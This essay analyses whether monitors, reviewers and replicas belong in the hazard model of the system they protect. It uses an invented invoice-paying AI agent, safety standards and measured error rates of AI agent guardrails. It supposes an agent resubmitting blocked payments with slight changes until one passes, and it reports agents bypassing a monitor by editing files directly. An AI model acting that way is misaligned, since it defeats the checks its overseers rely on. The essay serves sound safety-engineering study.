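# Whether an added monitor, reviewer or replica must be evaluated in the hazard model of the system it protects

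## Hazard models, and what monitors, reviewers and replicas are

People who run a risky system often make it safer by adding a safeguard, such as a monitor, reviewer or replica. For example, a bank puts a fraud filter on outgoing transfers, and a hospital has a second pharmacist check each prescription. A safeguard lowers risk when it works, but it is also a new part of the system that can break, make mistakes or interfere with work that was going well.

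An engineer can therefore estimate how much safer the system has become in two ways. One is to test the safeguard by itself and credit the system with the share of errors the safeguard catches. The other is to include the safeguard in the hazard model of the system it protects. A hazard model is an explicit account of which events, alone or together, cause which hazards and losses. The second way takes more work, and whether it is always necessary is an open question.

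Most of the vocabulary comes from safety engineering for missiles, aircraft and nuclear plants. Engineers now also apply it to AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks by calling software tools.

### The invoice agent

Suppose a company has an AI agent that reads each invoice, works out whom to pay and how much, and proposes a payment to the bank. Of the 10,000 payments it proposes each month, 1% are wrong, meaning the money would go to an account to which the company owes nothing. Each wrong payment loses 5,000 euros, so the 100 wrong payments lose 500,000 euros a month.

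The company then adds a monitor, a second program that checks every proposed payment before it reaches the bank and can block it. The monitor misses 10% of the wrong payments and blocks 2% of the correct ones. Each wrongful block costs 200 euros, say in staff time and late fees. All these figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

### Losses, hazards and safe states

A loss is an outcome that the people responsible for a system want to avoid. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in a handbook on hazard analysis, let the people with a stake in the system choose which losses to consider, and their examples include deaths and damaged reputations. For the company, the obvious loss is money paid to the wrong account. If a supplier stops delivering because a correct payment never arrived, that is also a loss, provided the company cares about it.

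A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss when conditions outside the system are unfavourable. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a nuclear plant, where the hazard is a release of radioactive material, and the wind direction and the nearness of a city help determine whether anyone dies. Engineers can influence the release but not the wind. In the invoice example, the hazard is that an order to pay the wrong account has gone to the bank. Whether the money can be recovered depends on the bank and the recipient's honesty, but in the invented figures it never is.

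Some of the literature defines "hazard" more narrowly. Sammarco and Fisher (2001), in *Programmable Electronic Mining Systems*, define it as an environmental or physical condition that can injure people, property or the environment. That definition suits a mine hoist better than a payment order, so the wider sense is more useful here.

A broken component can cause a hazard but is not a hazard in this sense. Leveson and Thomas list "brake failure" among the causes that analysts mistake for hazards, and a monitor crash is the same kind of cause. When the company adds its monitor, the existing hazard stays the same, but the list of its possible causes changes.

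The analyst also has to decide where the system ends. Leveson and Thomas describe a rental car company in coastal Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. When customers took the cars on ferries, the ferries' motion triggered the devices, and ferry traffic stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. An analyst who drew the system boundary around the car would find nothing wrong, because the device worked as its designers intended.

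Many safeguards work by putting the system into a safe state, a condition in which the hazard cannot arise or cannot do harm. Sammarco and Fisher describe shutdown systems that do this when mining equipment crosses preset limits. For the invoice agent, the safe state is a payment on hold, with the money still in the company's account. This protects only against the 5,000 euro loss, and holding a correct payment still costs 200 euros.

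### Three kinds of safeguard

What separates a monitor, a reviewer and a replica is the material each one receives and the power each one has over the outcome.

| Safeguard | What it receives | What it can do | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | The signals or actions of another component | Raise an alarm or block an action | A program that checks each proposed payment and can stop it |
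| Reviewer | A piece of work to judge | Approve, reject or change it | An accountant who sees the invoice beside the proposed payment and can correct the account number |
| Replica | The same input as the component it duplicates | Do the same task, so that one can cover for the other | A second agent that reads the same invoice and proposes its own payment |

The same AI model could fill any of these roles, so the label depends on the component's position in the system. The roles differ in power, which matters because a reviewer who can change an account number can also replace a right number with a wrong one, which a monitor that can only block cannot do. A replica has no influence until a rule or component, called the voter, combines its output with the original's.

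Sammarco and Fisher count any system that monitors another for safety purposes as a safety system itself, so it needs the analysis and documentation required of one. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) want every tool call and external message from an AI agent to pass through an independent checkpoint that the agent cannot disable or alter. The invoice monitor would meet that requirement only if the agent had no other way to reach the bank.

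That last condition concerns topology, the pattern of who passes information or commands to whom. Pan and colleagues compare several topologies for groups of AI agents. In a chain, evidence can degrade as each agent summarises it for the next. In a hub-and-spoke arrangement, everything passes through one coordinator, whose failure can stop the whole group. In a dense network of peers, the agents can reinforce a false consensus. The company's original topology was a single line from agent to bank. Adding the monitor changes the line to agent, monitor, bank and requires a new branch, because someone or something must deal with the blocked payments.

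### Failure modes

A failure mode is a specific way a component can fail. In *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) give the example of a doorbell, which can fail to ring when a visitor pushes the button, ring when nobody has pushed it, or keep ringing after the visitor lets go. They distinguish the mode from its mechanism, such as corroded contacts, and from its effect on the larger system.

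A monitor can fail in two ways that closely resemble the first two doorbell modes. Letting a wrong payment through is a missed hazard, a failure to act when it should. Blocking a correct payment is a wrongful intervention. These failures lead to different losses, so "the monitor fails" is too vague to analyse.

The effect of adding a replica can depend heavily on the failure mode. Stamatelatos and colleagues work through a two-phase system with two identical valves in parallel. In each phase, at least one valve must open, and both must close at the end. Per phase, each valve has a 1 in 10,000 probability of failing to open and a 2 in 10,000 probability of failing to close.

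If one valve fails to open, the flow can still pass through the other, but if one fails to close, the other can't stop the flow. Two valves over two phases give four chances of a failure to close, so the pair fails with a probability of about 8 in 10,000 (the chance that both fail to open is negligible). The handbook doesn't give the figure for a single valve, but the same arithmetic gives 2 in 10,000 for failures to open and 4 in 10,000 for failures to close, a total of 6 in 10,000. The second valve therefore nearly eliminates failures to open, but it doubles the chance of a failure to close and raises the overall chance of failure by a third. It could still be worth adding if a failure to open is much the worse accident.

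Two standard methods search for such problems from opposite directions. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst starts with the components, lists the ways each can fail, and traces what each failure does to the system. FMEA is good at finding single failures that matter, but Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that it does not consider combinations of faults.

In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method that Leveson and Thomas teach, analysts start with the losses and look for commands that could lead to them if given or withheld. They then look for reasons a controller might give or withhold those commands. They also look for cases like the ferry, where the parts interact badly although none has failed.

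### How a fault tree works

A fault tree is a hazard model drawn as a diagram. The analyst puts the unwanted event, called the top event, at the top and works backwards from it, identifying the immediate causes at each step. The branches end in basic events, which the analyst does not break down further.

Gates join the events. Under an OR gate, any one of the lower events is enough to produce the event above. In one of the handbook's examples, a valve is closed because of a hardware failure, a human error or a test. Under an AND gate, all the lower events have to occur. A spacecraft's main power line goes dead only if both fuel cells and the battery fail.

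The analyst can read the minimal cut sets off the finished tree. A minimal cut set is a combination of basic events that produces the top event but would not if any one of them were removed. The power line has one minimal cut set with three members, and the valve has three with one member each. A cut set with one member is a single point of failure, meaning that one fault is enough to cause the top event.

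Probabilities follow the gates. For rare events under an OR gate, the analyst can simply add them up, with a small error. An AND gate takes more care:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given that A has happened)

People often shorten this to P(A) × P(B), which is correct only when A and B are independent, meaning that the occurrence of one does not change the probability of the other. If they are dependent, Stamatelatos and colleagues require the analyst to write the dependency into the events under the gate.

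Leveson and Thomas give an example from aviation. After two lithium-ion batteries malfunctioned on aircraft within two weeks in 2013, it emerged that the system for clearing battery smoke from the cabin needed power from a unit that the battery malfunction had shut down. A battery fault alone could therefore leave smoke in the cabin, although the design appeared to require a separate failure of the smoke removal as well. For AI agents, Pan and colleagues likewise warn against multiplying the reliabilities of components without evidence that the components fail independently.

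### The invoice agent's tree, before and after

Before the company adds its monitor, the tree's top event, "money goes to the wrong account", has only one event directly beneath it, "the agent proposes a wrong payment", because everything the agent proposes goes straight to the bank. An OR gate beneath that event joins the ways it can happen. For example, the agent might misread an account number, accept a forged invoice, or confuse two suppliers with similar names. Each way is a minimal cut set with one member, and together they account for the 1%.

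To add the monitor to the tree, most people would keep the top event and put an AND gate with two inputs directly beneath it. One input is the old tree, "the agent proposes a wrong payment", with its probability of 1%. The other is a single new basic event, "the monitor misses it", with a probability of 10%. The product is 0.1%, or 10 wrong payments a month. The loss falls from 500,000 euros to 50,000, and every minimal cut set now has two members, so the tree shows no single point of failure.

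The multiplication in this naive tree is correct, because the 10% is already a conditional figure, the share of wrong payments that the monitor misses. But the monitor appears only as a factor that lowers risk, so the tree is still an analysis of the old system with one number added. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), which the 2002 handbook updates, holds that a design change produces a new system, which needs its own analysis.

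By the company's figures, the monitor blocks 2% of the 9,900 correct payments the agent proposes each month. At 200 euros each, these 198 wrongful blocks cost 39,600 euros a month. The fault tree omits them because it includes only faults that contribute to its top event, and a blocked payment sends no money to the wrong account. They need a second tree, with the top event "a correct payment does not go out". In that tree the monitor sits under an OR gate, so it can cause the top event on its own.

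The naive tree also has no branch for a monitor that is not running. If the monitor crashes and the system is fail-open, payments go through unchecked, and the rate of wrong payments returns to 1% until the monitor recovers. If the system is fail-closed, every payment stops, which makes the monitor a single point of failure for payments.

Both inputs to the AND gate can also fail from a shared cause. Suppose the agent and the monitor look up account numbers in the same supplier list. One false entry makes the agent propose the wrong account and the monitor approve it. That entry is a minimal cut set with one member, in a tree that appeared to have no cut sets of that size. A 10% miss rate measured in tests with an accurate list would not reflect this failure.

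Finally, the 1% on the left dates from before the monitor was added. Staff who used to glance over the payments may stop once they know that a program checks them. The agent may respond to a block by resubmitting the payment with slight changes until one version gets through. Either would change the 1%, but the naive tree has no line from the monitor back to the staff and the agent whose behaviour affects it.

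## The claim, its premises and its basis in safety standards

The gaps in the company's naive tree illustrate a general claim, that anyone who adds a monitor, reviewer or replica must evaluate it in the same hazard model as the system it protects. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A safeguard is a component with its own failure modes.
2. Some of these failure modes lead to losses the system already had to avoid, or to new ones.
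3. Adding the safeguard changes the system's dependencies and topology, so earlier results about the rest of the system may no longer hold.
4. A separate analysis of the safeguard cannot express joint failures, in which the safeguard and the system it protects fail together.
5. Therefore, the safeguard belongs in the same hazard model as the system.

Premises 1 and 2 show only that someone should analyse the monitor, and its vendor could do that in a separate report. Premise 3 adds that the company has to reopen its old analysis of the agent. Only premise 4 requires a single model, so a critic can accept the other three and still reject the conclusion.

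### How well the premises hold

Premise 1 is hard to dispute. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for AI that controls robots, lists several ways a monitor can fail, including gaps in coverage, stale information, wrong thresholds and more alerts than anyone can handle. Even a monitor with provably correct code can work from an outdated supplier list. Human oversight can also fail. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, includes oversight that "saturates" in its list of AI agent system failures, meaning events outpace the people who are supposed to intervene.

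Whether premise 2 holds depends on the safeguard. The invoice monitor satisfies it, since a wrongful block can leave a supplier unpaid. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a review of systems that authorise a machine's actions before it carries them out, warns that a correct block is useless once the machine has physically committed to the action, and that the delay for authorisation can itself be dangerous. It also cautions that stopping, calling a human or switching to a backup controller is safe only under certain conditions. A monitor that writes to a log nobody reads would be a better candidate for an exception, though it would barely qualify as a safeguard.

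The word "may" makes premise 3 easy to accept. Most of what the company knew about its agent, such as how often it misreads an account number, probably still holds after the monitor is added. The 1% error rate might not hold if staff have stopped glancing over the payments. Under the premise, the company has to check which results still hold, which is much less work than starting again.

Premise 4 has a precise version. Suppose one team reports that the agent gets 1% of payments wrong. A second team, using its own test payments, reports that the monitor would miss an error in 10% of payments. Let A be "the agent gets this payment wrong" and B be "the monitor would miss an error in this payment". The two reports give P(A) and P(B), but they only set limits on how often both are true of the same payment:

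max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

With these figures the limits are 0 and 1%, so between 0 and 100 wrong payments a month could get through, costing up to 500,000 euros. The naive tree's estimate of 10 payments is right only if the monitor misses 10% of the errors that this agent actually makes. Checking that requires studying the agent and the monitor together.

### What "same model" means

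Premise 4 is true almost by definition if "separate" means that the two teams never share their findings. In practice they can share them, so the strength of the claim depends on what counts as one model.

The analyses of the agent and the monitor have to use the same list of losses. If the monitor's vendor counts only the wrong payments that get through, while the company also cares about unpaid suppliers, neither analysis will count the 39,600 euros a month of wrongful blocks.

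The analyses of the agent and the monitor also have to share events. The agent's analysis might include "false entry in the supplier list" and the monitor's might include "reference data out of date". If both phrases refer to the same false entry, the analyst has to model it as a single event that feeds both branches, or they will miss the shared cause.

Finally, the hazard model must be able to represent a joint failure, such as "the agent proposes a wrong account and the monitor approves it", as an event with its own causes. A spreadsheet with one row and one failure rate per component can't do this.

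The company can divide the analysis among several documents, methods and teams. It could use a fault tree for wrong payments, STPA for blocked ones, and the vendor's list of failure modes for the monitor's internals, as long as any event that matters to both sides has the same name in each. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Safety of Machinery* (2024), which reproduces an international technical report on assessing machine risks, also treats the choice of tool as less important than a systematic process.

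On this reading, the claim is more modest than it sounds, because a vendor can make much of the joint analysis possible by listing everything the monitor depends on, without revealing any code. People can still reasonably dispute whether the company must look for shared events when the monitor seems too simple or too separate to have any.

### What the claim does not imply

The claim concerns how to evaluate a safeguard, and the evaluation may well favour the safeguard. Including wrongful blocks, the company loses 50,000 + 39,600 = 89,600 euros a month with the monitor, against 500,000 without it. On these figures the monitor is still well worth buying, so the claim does not imply that more safeguards make things worse.

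The claim also does not set a minimum accuracy. A monitor that missed half the wrong payments would save 250,000 euros a month if it never blocked a correct one, whereas one that scored very well in testing would be nearly worthless if the few errors it missed were the ones this agent makes.

The claim also doesn't require safeguards to be independent. The company may decide that maintaining two supplier lists costs more than it is worth and let the agent and the monitor use the same one. The claim permits this as long as the hazard model includes the possibility of a false entry in that list. Asserting that the agent and the monitor are independent doesn't remove the need for a joint analysis, because their independence can only be established by examining both for shared causes, which is a large part of that analysis.

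### What safety standards already require

Engineers who design medical devices, machines and industrial safety systems already work under rules that resemble the claim.

For medical devices, the international standard is ISO 14971. According to Pharma Intelligence's *Crosswalk*, which compares the 2007 and 2019 editions, clause 7.5 of the 2019 edition is headed "Risks arising from risk control measures", and the 2007 edition had a clause with the same heading. Van Vroonhoven (2022) writes in *Risk management for medical devices and the new BS EN ISO 14971* that the manufacturer has to check that the chosen measures do not introduce new risks or affect other ones. This requirement covers premise 2 and much of premise 3.

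Two other points in van Vroonhoven's account come closer to a shared model. When a protective measure is always part of a device's design, he discourages manufacturers from estimating the risk of a theoretical device without it, so they analyse the device and its safeguard together. He also says that when one measure controls two independent risks, the arrangement might be unacceptable even if each risk is acceptable by itself, presumably because both protections would be lost if that measure failed.

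IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, such as the automatic shutdown of a chemical plant. An introductory guide, *Functional safety and IEC 61508*, says that determining safety requires considering "the systems as a whole" and their environment. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes the standard, has also explained what to do about hazards that the safety system itself introduces. Its answer, reproduced in Omron's *How Do I Take Account Of Hazards*, recommends further hazard analysis while writing the safety system's requirements, including a search for any state of that system that could lead to a hazardous situation. It also cites clause 7.4.2.1, which calls for further analysis when a decision may change the basis of earlier decisions. This is very close to premise 3. The answer dates from 2005, but hazard and risk analysis is still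 clause 7.4 in IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the standard's third edition.

Under ISO 12100, the general standard for designing safe machinery, the designer assesses a risk, adds a protective measure, and checks whether the measure has created other hazards. If it has, the designer goes back and assesses those too. Schmidt, Görnemann and Schumacher, safety consultants at the sensor manufacturer SICK, tell designers to identify any additional risks when evaluating a measure, and warn them that they may have to repeat the entire process. The technical report that accompanies ISO 12100 advises designers to describe how an added measure interacts with the machine's other functions. A revised standard, CEN's *Safety of machinery* (2025), is in draft, with publication planned for April 2027.

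The EU AI Act has a weaker rule. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to run a risk management process. Under its fourth paragraph, as adopted in 2024, they must take into account how the Act's requirements for such systems, including human oversight, record-keeping and accuracy, might interact. A provider could comply by considering whether, say, extra logging makes oversight harder, without asking whether the overseer and the AI system could fail from the same cause. The high-risk duties have been postponed to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", National Law Review, July 2026). An agent that pays invoices would probably not count as high-risk.

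These rules support the premises about new and changed risks more directly than the premise about joint failures. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) addresses joint failures more explicitly in *Technical Basis to Review Hazard Analysis of Digital Safety Systems*, which it prepared for its licensing reviewers. The document points out that in older plants a reviewer could see the connections between safety components as wires and pipes, but in digital systems the connections are less obvious. Unrecognised connections can erode the benefit that designers expect from redundant and physically separate components. The document does not cover how to quantify risk, so a reviewer can look for shared dependencies without having a probability for any of them.

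The standards show that joint analysis is ordinary practice where failures can kill people, but not that it is worth the effort for every safeguard. A company whose worst possible mistake would cost 5,000 euros might sensibly do less.

### Self-adaptive systems and the part that analysts left out

Even safety researchers have sometimes left the safeguard out of the hazard model. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) is about systems that change their own behaviour while they run. Such a system has a managed part that does the work and a managing part that watches and adjusts it. In an underwater vehicle, for example, the managing part may lower the speed when a sensor starts taking readings less often, which makes it more like a reviewer than a monitor.

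Diemert and Weber reviewed the existing hazard analysis methods for these systems and found that all but one looked for causes of hazards only in the managed part. Analysts assumed that the managing part carried out its adjustments correctly. These methods resemble the company's naive tree. The exception, ENTRUST, checks models of both parts.

Diemert and Weber's remedy is an extended version of STPA. The analyst draws both parts in one control diagram, along with the probes that collect data for the managing part and the effectors that apply its changes. The analyst then sorts the adjustments into four types:

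| Type | Effect on safety functions | When engineers establish that an adjustment is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None intended | No such check needed |
| I | Yes | In advance, for all operating conditions |
| II | Yes | In advance, but only for certain conditions, which the system must confirm before acting |
| III | Yes | Not in advance, so the system must assess each option while running |

The type determines what the analyst has to look for. With Type II, for instance, the analyst asks what happens if the managing part has outdated information and wrongly concludes that the conditions are met. Even Type 0 needs some attention. In Diemert and Weber's example, a probe sends a controller so many network requests that the controller's critical tasks run short of processor time.

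They tried the method on a water heater, an underwater vehicle and a wireless sensor network that alerts security staff. For the sensor network, they identified 29 potentially unsafe commands (or missing commands), 33 scenarios that could lead to a hazard, and 48 countermeasures. In one scenario, interference weakens the network and the managing part needs to reconfigure it. But its goals conflict, so it can't find a configuration that satisfies all of them, and it produces no plan. The network stays as it is, and security staff get no alert when an incident occurs. An analyst who assumed that the managing part always worked would not have considered this scenario.

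The exercise shows that a single model can cover both parts without becoming unmanageable. It is weaker evidence that the model finds more hazards than separate analyses would, because Diemert and Weber did not compare the two. They also applied the method themselves, so it is unclear whether other analysts would get similar results.

### Rival views

A monitor that can only block payments can't increase the loss from wrong payments if nothing else changes, because any wrong payment that gets through with the monitor would also have got through without it. For this kind of monitor, that is a good argument for the view, held by some people, that layers of protection simply add up. But the argument holds only while the staff and the agent behave as before, and it leaves out payments that the monitor wrongly blocks.

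Others hold that engineers can assure a simple monitor by itself, because a small program with a narrow job is much easier to verify than the AI model it watches. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) partly supports this view. It proposes a separate safety layer that observes a robot's plans and commands through its own channels, partly to reduce the failures that the layer shares with the rest of the robot. If the separation works, engineers have fewer joint failures to model. They still have to confirm that it works, and they can't tell from the monitor's code alone whether the monitor shares a supplier list with the agent.

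The remaining alternative is end-to-end testing. The company would run the agent and the monitor together and count the wrong payments that get through, which would also catch interactions no analyst had thought of. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other machines, recommends testing safeguards both individually and together, since a shared failure can disable several of them. But a month of testing will probably miss a rare event, such as a false entry that gets into the supplier list once every two years.

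## Missed hazards and wrongful interventions

The first two premises are that a safeguard has its own failure modes and that some of them lead to losses. Both are easiest to test at the point where a monitor decides whether to block something. The monitor can miss a hazard or intervene wrongly. Studies of AI usually call a miss a false negative and a wrongful block a false positive. Part of the safety literature calls them Type 1 and Type 2 failures respectively, which is confusing because statisticians number the two errors the other way round.

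### Why fewer misses usually mean more wrongful blocks

Many monitors score each action for how suspicious it looks and block everything above a threshold, but the scores of harmful and legitimate actions overlap. A good forgery looks like an ordinary invoice, while a genuine invoice from a supplier that has just changed banks looks suspicious. If the company lowers the threshold, the monitor catches more forgeries but also blocks more genuine invoices from suppliers with new bank accounts, and raising it does the reverse.

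Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, shows the size of the effect. In its "auto mode", a second AI model checks risky actions so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. A fast filter, which has instructions to lean towards blocking, looks first, and a slower check re-examines whatever the filter flags. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for the filter alone and for the two stages together:

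| | Filter alone | Filter and slower check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful blocks, 10,000 real actions by staff's agents | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses, 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses, 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower check can only release actions that the filter has flagged. It therefore cuts wrongful blocks but can't reduce misses, and every dangerous action it releases by mistake is an additional miss.

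AI systems that review code show the same trade-off between missed defects and false alarms. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), adding an instruction to look for whatever the visible tests don't cover raised the defects caught from 33 to 67 out of 110, but it also raised the false alarm rate on correct code by 20.7 percentage points. In *Multi-Agent Code Verification via Information Theory* (2025), relaxing the checker's rules cut false alarms from 50% to 20% of correct programs, but the share of faulty programs it caught fell from 76% to 42%.

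Better evidence can sometimes reduce both errors, but more context can also reduce one while increasing the other. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI approver on 102 tasks in which a coding agent runs a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task has a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. When the approver saw only the command, 44.1% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm and it blocked 52.0% of the safe twins. When it could read the whole conversation, harm fell to 17.6%, but it blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. The conversation made the approver more likely to block without helping it tell the two cases apart.

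Wu and colleagues then ran each command in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose changes they could undo, and gave the approver a report of what the command had done. When the approver had both this report and the whole conversation, harm fell to 7.8% and wrongful blocks to 1.0%. The tasks favour this method, since the harm is in code that the other approvers never see. With a weaker AI model as the approver, the report cut wrongful blocks from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%.

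### When the monitor costs more than it saves

Whether the trade is worth making depends on how often each error can occur and what it costs. For the invoice agent, the calculation needs five quantities:

- p is the share of proposed payments that are wrong (1%).
- m is the share of wrong payments that the monitor misses (10%).
- f is the share of correct payments that it blocks (2%).
- c1 is the loss when a wrong payment goes through (5,000 euros).
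- c2 is the cost of a wrongful block (200 euros).

Without the monitor, the expected loss per payment is p × c1, or 50 euros. With the monitor, it is

p × m × c1 + (1 − p) × f × c2

which comes to 5 euros for misses plus 3.96 euros for wrongful blocks. Over 10,000 payments, these amounts give the familiar monthly losses of 500,000 euros without the monitor and 89,600 with it. Computer scientists Bev Littlewood and John Rushby likewise count both kinds of loss in their risk formula for monitored systems.

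The monitor breaks even when the loss is the same with and without it. Setting the two expressions equal and moving the misses to the other side gives

p(1 − m)c1 = (1 − p)f c2

The left side is the loss that the monitor prevents per payment, and the right side is the loss that it causes. Solving for p gives

p = f c2 / ((1 − m)c1 + f c2) = 4 / 4,504 ≈ 0.09%

If fewer than about 9 payments in 10,000 are wrong, the company would lose less money without the monitor. A better agent could bring it to that point although nothing about the monitor had changed:

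| Wrong payments | Loss without monitor | Loss through misses | Loss through wrongful blocks | Effect of monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500,000 | 50,000 | 39,600 | saves 410,400 |
| 0.1% | 50,000 | 5,000 | 39,960 | saves 5,040 |
| 0.05% | 25,000 | 2,500 | 39,980 | costs 17,480 |

As the agent improves, more of its payments are correct, so the monitor has more chances to block one wrongly. Wrongful blocks rise only from 198 to about 200 a month, because nearly all the payments were correct to begin with. The number of errors left to catch falls by more. When 1% of payments are wrong, the monitor stops 90 of them a month, and 69% of its blocks are wrongful. At 0.05%, it stops four or five, and 98% of its blocks are wrongful.

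This base-rate effect can make a monitor with good test results look poor in use. *StepShield* (2026) covers monitors that watch for agents going rogue, which happened in 8.1% of its test cases. An AI model acting as a judge caught 95.4% of those cases and raised false alarms on 5.6% of the others, so about 60% of its alerts were right. If only 1% of cases were rogue, the same error rates would make about 15% of its alerts right. A monitor that looked for fixed patterns caught 86% of the rogue cases but raised false alarms on 78% of the rest, so only about 9% of its alerts were right even at the 8.1% rate.

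The best threshold also depends on the base rate. Suppose the company's costs stay the same and the invoice monitor has the error rates that Anthropic measured on real actions, either for a fast filter alone or for the filter followed by a slower check. If 1% of payments are wrong, the filter alone would cost the company 201,300 euros a month and the combination 92,920, even though the combination misses more than twice as many wrong payments. The filter alone becomes the better choice once more than about 3% of payments are wrong. A company that set its threshold when the agent was new and unreliable should therefore set it again after the agent improves.

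The calculation leaves out the cost of running the monitor, and including it would raise the break-even point. It also holds m and f fixed while p falls. An agent that has stopped making easy mistakes may still make hard ones, which a monitor may also be more likely to miss. In that case, the monitor would stop being worth using sooner as p falls.

### Is a needless stop harmless?

Some people would reject the right side of the equation because a monitor that wrongly blocks something has only stopped it, and they consider stopping safe. This amounts to setting c2 to zero. The break-even point then also falls to zero, so any monitor that catches anything is worth having.

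For the invoice agent, c2 is small because a payment on hold is in a safe state, but the cost depends on how long the hold lasts. If blocked payments sat in a queue until suppliers stopped delivering, and each wrongful block cost 2,000 euros instead of 200, the break-even point would rise to about 0.9%. The monitor would then barely pay for itself at the present error rate.

An aircraft cannot simply stop in flight. Boeing gave the 737 MAX an automatic function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. MCAS was meant to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s in certain conditions, so it was only loosely a safeguard, but its failure was clearly a wrongful intervention. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, the sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise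 it. The crash killed all 189 people on board. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crash that also began with a false sensor reading killed another 157.

Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee, in its 2019 report on the Lion Air crash, listed MCAS's reliance on a single sensor as a contributing factor. Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS activated when it shouldn't, but not under the conditions in which that would occur. The US National Transportation Safety Board found, also in 2019, that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the unwanted movement without the sensor fault behind it, so the test pilots never faced the other alarms that the same fault would set off in a real cockpit.

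Cars are a less extreme case. Stopping is usually safe for a car, except when another car is close behind it at speed. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking therefore tests for both failing to brake and braking needlessly. In two of the tests, the automatic system must add less than 0.25 g of braking. In one, the car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate like those that cover holes during roadworks, and in the other it passes between two parked cars. These two tests can expose a crude fault, but they can't establish how often a car will brake needlessly over years of driving.

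The objection is much stronger at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator near Geneva. Its beams carry enough energy to wreck parts of the machine, and its safe state is to have no beam. *Machine Protection* (2016) describes more than 3,600 monitors around the ring that detect particles escaping from the beam. When a monitor or another device detects a failure, an interlock system requests a "beam dump", which steers the beams out of the ring. Instruments that detect abnormal beam conditions can request a dump within one turn of the beam, which takes less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

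*Introduction to Machine Protection* (2016) defines a false dump as one that stops operation when there is no risk, for example because a temperature sensor has given a wrong value. False dumps mainly waste beam time, and engineers deliberately accept some of that loss. *Machine Protection and Interlock Systems for Circular Machines* (2016) gives a design rule that the dump must fire if the cable that triggers it comes loose. Under this fail-closed design, physicists lose some data when the cable comes loose, whereas a fail-open design could leave the machine unprotected without anyone noticing.

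Engineers still try to keep false dumps rare, because an accelerator that keeps stopping produces little physics. But Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, argues that weighing protection against lost running time understates its value, because operators could not run such powerful beams without protection they trust. On that view, the LHC with its safeguards should be compared with a much weaker machine, and the time lost to false dumps then seems small.

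Even here, c2 includes more than lost time, because the dump can fail too. Fifteen magnets kick the beam out of the ring, and according to *Beam Transfer and Machine Protection* (2016), severe damage would follow if fewer than 14 of them fired. Redundant equipment should prevent this during the LHC's lifetime. The system also monitors the conditions needed for a clean dump, such as electricity, vacuum and cooling. If they deteriorate, it dumps the beam while it still can, even if nothing is wrong with the beam. The LHC's engineers thus treat the route to the safe state as a component with its own failure modes, as premise 1 requires.

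### Error rates of AI agent guardrails

Developers often call the monitors that check an AI agent's actions "guardrails". In 2026, several groups published both error rates for such monitors. Anthropic published figures for its auto mode, and *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode independently on tasks where the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a set of checks for mistakes such as missing details or skipped steps. Most of that team works for Vectara, which sells an agent platform. The table also includes Caper, a sandbox system built by Wu and colleagues.

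| Guardrail and study | Dangerous or faulty cases | Harmless or correct cases |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode (Anthropic) | missed 17% of 52 real actions | blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions |
| Auto mode (Ji and colleagues) | missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones among 160 actions | blocked 31.9% of the safe ones among the same 160 |
| Auto mode with an OpenAI model as its classifier (Wu and colleagues) | 62.7% of 102 tasks ended in harm | blocked 3.9% of 102 safe twins |
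| Caper (Wu and colleagues) | 7.8% of the same 102 tasks ended in harm | blocked 1.0% of the same 102 twins |
| Checks on tool calls (Naik and colleagues) | left 121 of 151 failed runs uncorrected (80%) | blocked 2 of 429 successful runs (0.5%) |

The three rows for auto mode differ widely. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their result and Anthropic's to the different tasks and see no contradiction. The change of classifier may explain part of Wu and colleagues' result. Either way, a buyer can't treat m and f as fixed properties of a monitor, because they depend on the actions that reach it. For the invoice agent, those actions are the agent's own payments.

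Some actions never reach the monitor. In the test by Ji and colleagues, 36.8% of the 253 actions that changed something were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without consulting its classifier. The miss rate for the whole system, including these edits, was 81.0%. Agents often edited a file directly when their usual command was unavailable, so they bypassed the monitor without intending to.

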